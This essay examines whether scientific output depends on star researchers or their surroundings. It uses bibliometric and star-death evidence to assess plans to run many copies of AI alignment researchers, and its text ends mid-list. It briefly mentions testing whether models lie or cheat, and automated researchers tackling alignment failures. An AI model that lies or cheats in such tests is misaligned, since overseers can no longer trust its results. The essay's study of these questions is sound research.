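# Do research breakthroughs depend on individual stars or on their surroundings? The evidence, and what it implies for copying top AI researchers

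## What is claimed when people propose copying the best AI researchers?

A star scientist is a researcher in the extreme upper tail of output or influence, such as a chemist whose papers are cited more than those of 99% of colleagues. Sociologists and economists of science have long disagreed about how much of a star's results come from talent and how much from the ecosystem. The ecosystem is everything outside the researcher that the research uses, including colleagues, students, equipment, funding, shared knowledge, critics and institutions. For the chemist, that means people such as the technician who keeps the spectrometer running and the rival who finds the mistake in a draft.

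Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers, and some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, hope to make an AI as good at research as a top human expert and then run a very large number of copies. They want this above all for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Thousands of copies might do in months what would otherwise take decades if a handful of exceptional people account for most progress, but they might do much less if progress comes mostly from researchers' surroundings and those surroundings don't change.

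Much alignment research looks like ordinary machine learning. Researchers train a model, test whether it lies or cheats under some condition, then change the training and test again. Others work on interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations to find out what it is doing, or on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Some alignment research is conceptual, such as arguing over which plan for a very powerful system would be safe, and experiments often cannot settle those arguments.

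A copy here means an additional worker with the same skills and knowledge as an existing one. Current plans involve copying AI models, not people. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, and its owner can load the same file onto more chips and give each running instance its own task. All the instances start with the same knowledge and differ only in their instructions, what they read while working, and the random element in their output. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* mentions a proposal to copy people by emulating the brains of 50 human alignment researchers on computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, but the technology to do this does not exist. The companies have in mind an AI that matches top researchers at their work, which leaves open whether it would match them in everything that made them good.

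### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, gave the idea its best-known form in a 2022 essay called *alignment mvp*. MVP stands for "minimal viable product", the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike argued that humans might be unable to find a complete solution to alignment, but could pursue the smaller goal of building an AI capable enough to do good alignment research and aligned enough for people to rely on its help. That AI would then work on aligning its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try more things in parallel. Leike also thought it much easier to recognise a promising idea than to have one, so researchers could generate a hundred or even a million ideas with a model and keep the best. Talent was then the main limit on the field,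 which had more good projects than people to pursue them. Automation would let organisations "transform compute [computing power] (and thus capital) into alignment progress".

Leike made the strongest version of the claim a year later, in an interview published as *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). OpenAI had just set up a "superalignment" team under him and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far and given it until mid-2027 to work out how to align superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than people. Leike said that automating 99 or 99.9 percent of the team's tasks would give 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much research output. If AI began to improve very quickly, he said, automated researchers might keep up by doing the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week. He added that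 recruiting AI was easier than recruiting humans, since "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips that run the models. OpenAI has since disbanded the team, and Leike has moved to its rival Anthropic.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more guarded version in *can we safely automate alignment research*. Carlsmith borrows Leike's term and sets the milestone at AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Carlsmith argues that if humans alone could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, they could also build this AI researcher, which is no harder, and would then have more labour of the same quality, working faster. Carlsmith allows that this might not be enough, because the problem might not yield to any amount of top-human-level research, or a company could reach the milestone and then run out of time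 or devote too little computing power, money and staff to using it. Carlsmith also regards the difficulty of evaluating the research as a central obstacle to reaching the milestone.

By January 2026, Leike thought the automated researcher was close. *Alignment is not solved* describes the goal as "a model that's as good as us at alignment research" and that its makers trust more than themselves to do it well. By then, Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all of the research code, and its versions had been passing the alignment team's brainstorming interview since Claude Sonnet 3.7.

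OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has met its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says such a system could also do alignment research. But it also says it cannot assume that alignment will progress as fast as capabilities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes for a slowdown.

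Anthropic's chief executive has gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow down so that work on risks can keep up. It says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems improve AI by themselves. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A company that expected copies to multiply its alignment work a thousandfold within weeks would have little reason to reassign a hundred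 people. Both companies seem to treat automated research as one part of a plan that still needs time and human staff.

### The copying argument

Leike's original case rested on a shortage of researchers in general. The version about stars adds a claim about which researchers matter. None of these writers sets the reasoning out in full, but it needs five steps, and together they make up the copying argument:

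1. A few researchers produce most of the important results.
2. The cause lies in what those researchers carry with them (skill, knowledge, and research taste, which is skill at choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing) and not in their position.
3. A copy reproduces whatever it is that they carry.
4. Further copies add new work instead of repeating the work of earlier ones.
5. The other inputs to research keep pace with the number of copies.

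So running many copies multiplies alignment progress.

Each step can fail while the rest hold. A researcher might lead the field because a company gave them access to its newest model before anyone else. A laboratory could give a thousand copies of that researcher the same access, but they could not all be first. An AI might also equal the best researchers on everything its makers know how to test, yet lack judgement that nobody has found a test for. Or the copies might be excellent but too alike, so that many may name the same experiment when asked for the most promising next one.

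The last step concerns complementary inputs, which make research labour more productive and cannot be fully replaced by more labour. For example, ten astronomers who share one telescope do not collect ten times as many observations as one.

Human attention is an input of this kind, and here the limit is simple to calculate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, covers the case where a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

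S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large *s* grows, S never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* applies this rule to Leike's figures. If an AI instantly does 90 of 100 one-hour tasks, ten hours of human work remain, so the job goes ten times faster. Automating half the work makes it at most 2 times faster, automating 99 percent at most 100 times, and automating 99.9 percent at most 1,000 times. Fitting even one thousand years of work into a week would take a speedup of 52,000 times, so the AI would have to do about 99.998 percent of the work.

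In a more realistic case from the same essay, an AI writes papers that would each have taken a person 100 hours, and a human researcher needs one hour to read and evaluate each one. Research would then go 100 times faster, producing roughly two years of work a week, which would still transform the field. The calculation already treats the AI's work as instantaneous, so the speedup would increase only with more human readers or faster reading, not with more copies of the AI.

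The claim that AI will speed up alignment research somewhat is weaker and needs much weaker premises. It requires only that a shortage of workers slows some of the research and that AI can do part of that work. It could be true even if stars don't matter at all and the copies' work overlaps a good deal. Leike falls back on this position in *Alignment is not solved*. He argues that if research taste is hard to automate, researchers will still get far more done once AI does all the engineering, because they spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions of taste.

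Some evidence already supports the weaker conclusion. Leike mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If a manager values 90 people with the tools as much as 100 without them, the tools make each person's work worth about 1.1 times as much to that manager. With 75 people, the figure is 1.33. These numbers are far below 1,000, though they are probably too low for today because the poll is a year old and the models have improved a great deal since. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure is larger, but it measures hours run rather than results, and OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics.

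Even a large number of copies might not make anyone safer, because safety depends on how fast alignment progresses relative to capabilities. Leike raised this problem in *alignment mvp*: most empirical alignment work resembles other machine learning research, so an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. A year later, Leike offered a partial answer in a conversation with Filan. Far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more in proportion to its size. That seems right only if companies also give the alignment copies a comparable share of the chips, since computing power limits how many copies each field can run.

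### Removal, arrival and duplication

Most studies of star scientists don't test these claims directly, though they can seem to because people confuse three separate questions about stars. The first is removal, or what a field and its members lose when a star disappears. The second is arrival, or what an institution gains when a star joins it. The third is duplication, or what a second, identical star adds where one is already at work.

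Let F(*n*) be the output of a research field with *n* identical stars and otherwise fixed surroundings. Removing the only star changes output from F(1) to F(0). A star's arrival at a single institution makes a similar difference there, but it is usually mixed up with the effects of the money and posts that came with the star. Duplicating a star changes the field's output from F(1) to F(2), and the argument for copying depends on F(1,000) being many times F(1).

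One of these differences is a poor guide to the others. Suppose a mathematician can prove a theorem that no colleague would ever have proved. Losing that person would mean losing the theorem, but a second identical mathematician would add nothing to that result, since a theorem needs proving only once. Now suppose a laboratory employs 100 equally able engineers on a long list of separate tasks. If one dies, the laboratory loses only about 1 percent of its output, yet adding ten thousand more such engineers, with equipment to match, could multiply its output many times over. So the size of the loss after a star's death cannot settle whether the copying argument is right.

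Another complication is spillovers, the effects one researcher has on the output of others. For example, a star at a seminar might suggest the control experiment that rescues a student's paper. When a star dies, colleagues lose this help along with the star's own papers. When a star moves, new colleagues gain the help and old ones may lose it, so one university's gain can be no gain for science as a whole. Copying a star does not necessarily double the spillovers either, since a second identical star would have suggested the same control experiment to the same student.

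Even for removal and arrival, simple comparisons can mislead. Stars and good surroundings attract each other, so comparing departments with and without stars risks crediting the star with the effects of the department's money. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, which are outside events that change one factor almost at random and so help to reveal cause. One example is the sudden death of a scientist in mid-career. The death is unrelated to how productive the scientist's collaborators would otherwise have been, so if their output then falls, the loss is a likely cause.

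Nearly all the historical evidence comes from deaths, dismissals, moves and hires, so it concerns what happens when a scientist leaves or arrives. Nobody has ever had two identical human scientists work side by side. Anyone with the chips can run identical copies of an AI model this way, and experiments have begun on what Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested such agents on ten kinds of alignment failure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

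## How unequal is scientific output, and does the inequality reflect ability?

The argument for copying top researchers starts from the claim that a few researchers produce most of the important results. Counts of papers and citations support this claim in nearly every field. They are much weaker evidence for the argument's second step, that the cause is the researchers' own qualities, because several quite different processes would produce the same unequal counts.

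### Lotka's law and later counts

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka published a study of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts*, an index of the chemical literature, between 1907 and 1916. He found that a small fraction of them had written most of the papers (Wang and Barabási, 2021, *Productivity of a Scientist*). The number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with a single paper, the law predicts 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

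We can turn these ratios into shares by dividing each by the sum of the whole series (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on), which is π²/6, or about 1.645. The share of authors who publish exactly one paper is then 6/π², or about 61 percent. Only about 6 percent publish ten or more. If nobody writes more than 100 papers and every paper has one author, that 6 percent writes about 45 percent of all papers.

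Lotka's law is a power law, meaning that the number of authors with a given number of papers falls as a fixed power of that number. The main alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) warns that the two are notoriously hard to tell apart and that log-normal curves usually fit better. The choice matters mostly for the most productive researchers, since a power law allows for more people whose output far exceeds even that of other stars.

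Newer counts also show a skew, but its size varies a good deal. *The contribution of star scientists to overall sex differences in research productivity* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Caprasecca, 2009) examined some 29,000 scientists at Italian universities from 2001 to 2003. In those three years, 38.5 percent of them published nothing in the journals covered. Stars, defined as the top 10 percent of publishing scientists in each speciality (about 12 percent with ties), produced 35 percent of the papers, averaged across disciplines. Their share was 23 percent in veterinary pharmacology and toxicology and 57 percent in environmental-technical physics.

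Between 1980 and 2000, research output in evolutionary biology became more concentrated among the top scientists but less concentrated in the top departments. *Collaboration, Stars, and the Changing Organization of Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2015) measured output by weighting each paper by its citations in the field's four main society journals. The share produced by the top 20 percent of scientists rose from about 70 percent to about 80 percent, while the share produced by the top 20 percent of departments fell from about 75 percent to 60 percent.

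Those percentages exclude everyone with fewer than three papers, about 140,000 of 171,000 names, so the top 20 percent is the top fifth of fairly committed researchers. The study also gave every co-author full credit for a paper, but dividing the credit produced similar results.

The most influential papers are even more concentrated. Wang and Barabási cite an analysis of more than 15 million scientists in which fewer than 1 percent published every year from 1996 to 2011. Members of this small group had their names on 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of papers with over 1,000 citations. The last figure exaggerates how much of the work the group did, because a paper with twenty authors counts towards it even if only one of them belongs to the group. The head of a large laboratory can also publish every year more easily than someone who works alone.

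### Shockley's eight hurdles

One scientist can publish ten or a hundred times as much as another with similar training. People rarely differ this much at anything else. At the 2016 Olympics, for example, Usain Bolt won the 100 metres in 9.81 seconds, and the runner-up was less than 1 percent slower. Why is the gap between scientists so much larger?

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, proposed an answer in 1957. Shockley had collected publication records from laboratories such as Los Alamos and Brookhaven and found that they followed a log-normal curve. He suggested that a researcher must clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes that a journal demands. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing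 the first hurdle, *p*₂ the second and so on, the researcher's output *N* is proportional to the product:

N ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈.

If an average researcher has an even chance of clearing each of the eight hurdles, the chance of clearing them all is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. A colleague who is 50 percent better at each hurdle has a 75 percent chance at each and clears all eight about 10 percent of the time. That colleague produces about 26 times as much (1.5⁸) without being a genius at any one of them.

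Such people are rare for the same reason. If the eight abilities are independent, only one researcher in 256 is better than the median at all eight. The gap in output also depends on how hard the hurdles are. If an average researcher cleared each hurdle 80 percent of the time, somebody who never failed would publish only about six times as much.

Halving any one factor halves the total. A copy that matched the star on seven factors but was half as good at finding problems would produce 13 times the average instead of 26, and halving a second factor would reduce that to about 6. If the copy's problem-finding were only a tenth of the average, it would produce 1.7 times the average even with the star's other seven strengths. An AI system could therefore write, code and revise as well as the best researchers and still achieve far less.

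Collaborators can make up for some of a researcher's weaknesses. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog essay on the 1957 paper, stresses that one ability close to zero brings the whole product close to zero, but a reader replied that researchers can work with people who are strong where they are weak. Similarly, a person with good judgement could choose problems for a team of AI copies that lacks it, but the team's output would then depend on how many problems that person can choose well in a day.

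Shockley's model is hard to confirm. He measured papers and patents but not the eight abilities. Multiplying independent factors does produce something close to a log-normal curve, but so does any process in which success grows in proportion to earlier success. The model also describes publishing, which is only loosely connected with discovery. Wang and Barabási point out that laboratory technicians in some fields have their names on hundreds of papers, and that most productive scientists never make a lasting contribution.

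### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known alternative explanation in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), named after a Gospel verse which says that those who have will receive more. Drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, Merton argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. Credit then brings grants, able students and invitations, which make the next success more likely, so two equally able researchers could end up with very different records because one had a good first year.

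Differences in productivity between scientists often persist throughout their careers. In *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, Kwiek and Szymula (2025) followed 320,564 scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They ranked each scientist by productivity against others in the same discipline at the early, middle and late stages of a career. About half of those in the top 10 percent stayed there at the next stage, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Moves from the bottom to the top, or the reverse, happened in at most 1 percent of cases.

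Lasting differences in ability would keep the same people on top, but so would an early advantage that grew over time. Kwiek and Szymula discuss both explanations, but ranking people over time cannot distinguish between them. Their sample includes only scientists who were still active in 2023, so it leaves out early stars who quit.

Evolutionary biology shows how an advantage of position can grow without anyone becoming more able. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that email and cheap communication helped stars most, because stars had more former students and junior colleagues at other universities to work with. In the simplest version of their model, a scientist has *n* such contacts, the value of working with each is a random number between 0 and *M*, and the scientist picks the best one. The expected value of that best partnership is

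E = M × n/(n + 1).

A scientist with one contact can expect 0.5*M*, and one with nine can expect 0.9*M*. If better technology raises *M* from 1 to 2, the first gains 0.5 and the second gains 0.9. The model assumes only that the star has more people to choose from, not that the star is cleverer or has better students. It would also explain why departments lost ground while individuals gained, since many of the stars' contacts worked at lower-ranked institutions. The paper offers this as a conjecture, supported by evidence that the pool of distant former collaborators grew much faster for the top 50, 100 and 200 scientists than for everyone else.

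A direct test of the Matthew effect has to hold the quality of the work fixed while the scientist's standing changes. *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) did this by looking only at articles that biomedical researchers had published before becoming Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, a prestigious American appointment. The appointment could not have improved those articles. If citations to them rose more than citations to closely matched articles by other people, the cause had to be the new status.

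Citations rose, but the effect was small and brief. It was larger when readers had more reason to be unsure of an article's quality and when the scientist had been less prominent before. So fame by itself probably explains little of the citation gap between stars and others, at least among researchers successful enough to be candidates for such an appointment. By design, the test excludes any effect of the appointment's money on their later research.

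Advantages in funding seem to compound more strongly. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared young Dutch researchers whose grant applications had scored just above or just below the cut-off. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much funding as the losers, partly because the losers stopped applying.

This kind of advantage is hard to copy because a star's advantage is partly a larger share of something in fixed supply, such as a field's attention or a year's best doctoral students.

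### Luck, and a factor called Q

Chance can account for much of the inequality in scientific output. Pluchino, Burgio and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Interdisciplinarity in Physics*, simulated the careers of 7,303 physicists, using parameters set from real publication records for 1980 to 2009. Each simulated physicist had a fixed talent, drawn from a narrow bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Opportunities, such as a chance meeting or a sudden idea, moved at random. When one came close enough to a physicist, the physicist turned it into papers with a probability equal to their talent, and the number of new papers grew with the number they had already published.

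The simulation reproduced the skewed distributions of papers and citations among the real physicists. The most talented simulated physicists were not necessarily the most successful, because a moderately able one with several early opportunities could pull ahead of a brilliant one with none. This shows only that small differences in talent can produce such skewed results when combined with luck and compounding advantages. The narrow spread of talent was an assumption, and a simulation with a wider spread and less luck might have fitted the records too.

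In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang, Deville and colleagues used real careers to try to separate the effect of luck from that of the individual scientist. They first found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. Big hits tend to come fairly early only because scientists publish more papers then.

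They explained this with a simple equation. The number of citations that a paper by scientist *i* collects in ten years is

c = Qᵢ × p,

where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and *Q* is a number that belongs to the scientist. Someone with a *Q* of 4 can expect four times as many citations as someone with a *Q* of 1 from an equally lucky paper. The authors estimated *Q* from the average of the logarithm of citations over all of a scientist's papers, which stops one freak success from dominating. It stayed roughly stable throughout a career.

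*Q* is the best evidence in these studies that stars differ from other scientists in some lasting way. It distinguishes repeated success from a single lucky paper, and the impact of each paper from the number of papers. Its stability also counts against the strongest form of the Matthew effect. If growing fame were driving citations, a scientist's papers should receive steadily more of them over time, and *Q* should rise.

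*Q* cannot separate the effect of the person from that of a good position that lasts just as long. If one biologist spends thirty years at a rich institute with excellent students and well-known colleagues, while an equally able one teaches at a small college, the first may well have the higher *Q* throughout. Comparing people who change jobs would help, since a prestigious workplace can itself raise output. But *Q* alone averages over everything that stays the same in a career, so calling it ability is an interpretation.

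The value of a copy depends on whether *Q* belongs to the researcher or the institute. If it belongs to the researcher, every project by a copy is another random draw multiplied by the star's *Q*, so more projects produce more hits. If it belongs mostly to the institute, the copies need the institute as well. In both cases the copies must choose different projects, because repeating a project adds no new draw.

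### Do ordinary scientists matter?

Even if stars differ from their colleagues in ability, they might depend on other scientists' modest work. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of mediocre people. According to what sociologists call the Ortega hypothesis, ordinary scientists supply the measurements and minor results that famous ones build on.

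Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the hypothesis in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972) by looking at which earlier work physicists cited. If it were right, important papers should draw on many obscure ones. The Coles found instead that physicists, including less distinguished ones, mostly cited work by a small group of eminent colleagues. They concluded that only a few scientists contribute to progress and suggested that science could train fewer people without slowing down.

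Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff tested the same idea on a much larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (2010). They examined the references in the papers published in 2003 across the life, health, physical and social sciences. In every area, highly cited papers referred to earlier highly cited papers more often than moderately cited papers did, which again favours the Coles' view.

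Both studies assume that citations record what a paper depended on. MacRoberts and MacRoberts disputed this in *Testing the Ortega Hypothesis* (1987), arguing that scientists cite only a fraction of the work that influences them. The omissions are unlikely to be random. Physicists do not usually cite the person who calibrated the detector, the student who showed that an approach fails, or a technique that has become standard. If a famous scientist reviews forty small studies, the next paper may cite only the review.

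Co-authorship data support Ortega's claim more than citation data do. Agrawal and colleagues found that in evolutionary biology, the average number of authors per paper rose from 2.3 in 1980 to 3.8 in 2005, while the average gap in rank between two co-authors' institutions widened from about 30 places to about 55. The growing share of output credited to stars therefore came from teams that increasingly included people from less prestigious institutions. These junior partners may have been replaceable, so the evidence does not fully support Ortega's claim, but it is hard to believe that the stars could have produced the same work without them.

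Another problem with the Coles' conclusion about training fewer scientists is that nobody knows in advance which students will make important discoveries. If only one in a hundred does, cutting the number of students in half could lose half of the discoveries. Proponents of copying can avoid this problem in principle, because they would copy a researcher after seeing the results. But they cannot assume that the star's uncited helpers will be copied too.

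### How far the best AI researchers exceed the median

None of these studies covers the companies that build frontier AI, which keep much of their best work secret. The most widely discussed figures for these companies come from forecasters who asked people there to guess.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) needed such a figure in *Takeoff Forecast* to predict how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Eight people answered, and the median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the replies.

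The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better selection of experiments, a large part of research taste. If the factors multiply, the other differences between the best and the median, such as coding and speed, account for a factor of only about 1.9. Real companies already employ some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that raising everyone to the top level would make such a company about 2.5 times faster, with a range from 1.25 to 5.

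The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that work, released *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* at the end of 2025. Taste is central to the model because computing power for experiments soon becomes scarce. Once coding is automatic, faster coding adds little, and progress depends on how informative each experiment is. In the model's fastest scenarios, AI systems improve their own taste, and that alone is enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last.

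In the newer model, a top researcher, about three standard deviations above the median, has taste worth roughly 3.7 times the median's. The model also assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the value of taste by about the same factor, which was checked against a survey with 12 respondents. Without a limit, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have taste worth 3.7³, or about 50, times the median's. The model includes a ceiling that lowers this figure, but there are no data on what such taste would be worth, because no human researcher has been that far above the median.

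These estimates rest on very little evidence. The eight respondents were friends of the authors, not a random sample, and they were judging an imaginary company. They had also seen their best colleagues only in the positions those colleagues held, perhaps with more computing power and first choice of projects, so their answers may mix taste with position just as *Q* does. Selective hiring could bias the estimates in the other direction, because the gap between the best and median researchers at frontier companies may be narrower than the gap in the field at large. The forecasters acknowledge the problem. The 2025 forecast carries a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and the newer model describes many of its parameter values as intuitive guesses.

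Taste has also proved difficult to measure directly. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53 percent of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Agreement rose to 68 percent for preferences held with strong confidence after the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

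Taste may still be real despite this result. The proposals came from one AI model and often answered the same question, so many of them may have been about equally good. When Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs with a clear gap in scores, agreement reached 77 percent. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of those pairs. But the benchmark measures agreement with other researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded. A researcher with exceptional taste might therefore score badly for correctly disagreeing with the majority.

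If the survey answers are nevertheless about right, copies of a company's best researcher would make progress perhaps three to six times as fast as the same number of copies of its median researcher. That is a large gain, but far from the factor of 1,000 that Leike once mentioned. Most of a speedup that large would have to come from the number and speed of the copies, and would be nearly as available to a company that had automated only its median researcher.

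## What happens to collaborators and to the field when a star dies?

Counts of papers and citations cannot separate a star's ability from the advantages of the star's position. A sudden death helps to separate them, because it removes the person but leaves the university, the funding agencies and the colleagues in place. Economists have used such deaths to study how much a star's collaborators publish afterwards and how the star's field develops. The collaborators usually do worse, but the field often does not, because new people enter it.

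### The design

Even in a natural experiment such as a sudden death, simply comparing a coauthor's output before and after could mislead, because a scientist's output also changes with age and as science as a whole grows. The economists therefore match each bereaved scientist with a similar one whose star coauthor lived, and compare how the two scientists' output changed.

Economists estimate the effect of a star's death by comparing the change in a bereaved scientist's output with the change for a matched scientist who didn't lose a star, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the bereaved scientist published 20 papers in the years before the death and 21 in the same number of years afterwards, while the matched scientist went from 20 to 23. The bereaved scientist's output grew by a factor of 1.05 and the matched scientist's by a factor of 1.15, so the estimated loss is 1 − 1.05/1.15,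 or about 9 percent.

With thousands of scientists, they make the comparison by fitting an equation of roughly this form:

expected output = exp(β × D + age effect + year effect + pair effect).

D is 0 until the star dies and 1 from the following year. The pair effect controls for everything about a star and coauthor that doesn't change, such as the coauthor's talent. The death multiplies output by exp(β), so a β of −0.092 means a fall of 8.8 percent.

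The method assumes that the two groups would have continued on similar paths if no star had died. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the paths had already separated before the death.

### Coauthors publish less

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this design to American medical research. They started with 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession. Each met at least one of seven criteria, such as exceptional citations or grant income, membership of the National Academy of Sciences, or an early-career prize. Of these, 248 died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. The economists looked up the causes of death, mostly in obituaries, and excluded 136 people whose colleagues could have seen the death coming. The remaining 112 died at an average age of 57 and had, on average,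 139 papers and 47 coauthors on the faculties of American medical schools.

This gave 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor. Most pairs were not close. The median pair had written one paper together, and on average more than nine years had passed since their last joint paper. Many of the coauthors ran their own laboratories. The data left out students and junior researchers who never became faculty members, so the results show more about how stars affect their peers than about how they affect the people they train.

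After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by 8.8 percent, or by 8.2 percent when the analysis included the matched scientists. Output is the number of papers, each weighted by its journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite an average article in that journal. Some of the loss is papers that the coauthor and the star would have written together, but output still fell by a little over 5 percent when Azoulay and colleagues counted only papers written without the star. As a check, they repeated the analysis using imaginary death dates for the matched scientists' stars and found an effect very close to zero.

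The loss grew with time, becoming statistically significant three to four years after the death, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering. Grief would probably have had its largest effect at the start. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the loss was delayed because coauthors kept using the star's last insights for a while. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, also typically run for three to five years, so some coauthors may not have felt the star's absence until they next had to apply. The loss was greatest for coauthors early in their careers, and there was none for those who had earned their last degree more than 25 years before.

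A loss of 5 percent is small for one person, but across 47 coauthors it equals the independent work of about two and a half scientists, in addition to whatever the star would have published.

### Lost ideas or lost favours?

A well-connected star can help a coauthor without contributing to the science, for example by supporting a grant application or introducing a useful partner. If coauthors suffer because they lose such favours, the grant money and journal space probably go to other researchers, and science as a whole may lose little. Copying the star's knowledge would not restore the favours. But if coauthors suffer because they lose a source of ideas, science loses too. This explanation would also support the second step of the copying argument, that stars succeed because of what they carry with them and not because of their position.

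Another, more ordinary explanation is that the star was the only person on a team who could do a certain analysis and could not be replaced. If so, the closest and most recent collaborators should lose the most. Azoulay and colleagues found that these collaborators did lose somewhat more than casual ones, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. Missing skills on current projects also cannot easily explain why the loss is permanent and affects people who had not written with the star for a decade.

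To test for favours, the economists looked at the coauthors who should have had the most to lose. They found no significantly larger fall among coauthors of stars who had recently served on NIH review panels or had collaborators on them. They also found none among the star's former trainees, or among coauthors of stars who were exceptionally well funded or who linked many otherwise separate scientists.

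The results were different for measures of ideas. The National Library of Medicine tags each biomedical paper with subject headings from a list of about 25,000, so the economists could calculate how much a coauthor's independent work overlapped with the star's. The quarter of coauthors with the most overlap suffered a markedly larger loss. The paper reports their loss as 12.2 percent, but its regression results imply that this is roughly the extra loss on top of the 6.5 percent lost by other coauthors, which would make the total about 17 percent. Coauthors of the most cited stars also seemed to lose more than those of other stars, though this difference was only weakly significant.

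Working in the same place made no difference. Coauthors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. This result is hard to interpret, because local colleagues may lose the star's advice and protection while gaining from whatever the university does to make up for the death. (The dismissals of scientists in Nazi Germany are a better test of what departments lose.)

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that each star had been at the centre of an "invisible college", a sociologists' term for a scattered group of researchers who work on the same problems and exchange ideas, with a few eminent people at the core. When the star died, new ideas reached the group more slowly. Coauthors whose only link to the star was that both had appeared in the middle of a long list of authors lost nothing, and they may never have spoken to the star at any length. These coauthors could read the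 star's papers as easily as anyone, so those who did suffer had probably been getting something from the star in person.

The economists describe their case as circumstantial, and they could not rule out every kind of favour. They had no data on influence over journals, and stars may have been editors or recommended their protégés' work to editors. Some of their tests were also weak. Only about five of the 112 stars had sat on an NIH panel in their last five years, too few to show much about the value of a seat. The estimate for close collaborators is so imprecise that their loss could have been as much as 15 percent greater than that of casual ones. The evidence suggests that collaborators' losses came from losing the star's ideas rather than the star's favours, but a mixture of the two would also fit.

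### Helpful scientists and merely productive ones

If a star's ideas matter to colleagues, they should matter more when the star is generous with them. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, tested this with the deaths of 149 immunologists. To measure helpfulness, Oettl used a program to extract the names of people thanked in the acknowledgements of 50,541 articles published in *The Journal of Immunology* between 1950 and 2007.

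Oettl counted a scientist as highly productive if they had ever been in the top 5 percent for the year on both citations and publications weighted by impact factor. A scientist counted as highly helpful if they had ever been in the top 20 percent for the year on acknowledgements, which in 1995 took only three thank-yous. This sorted the dead scientists into four types:

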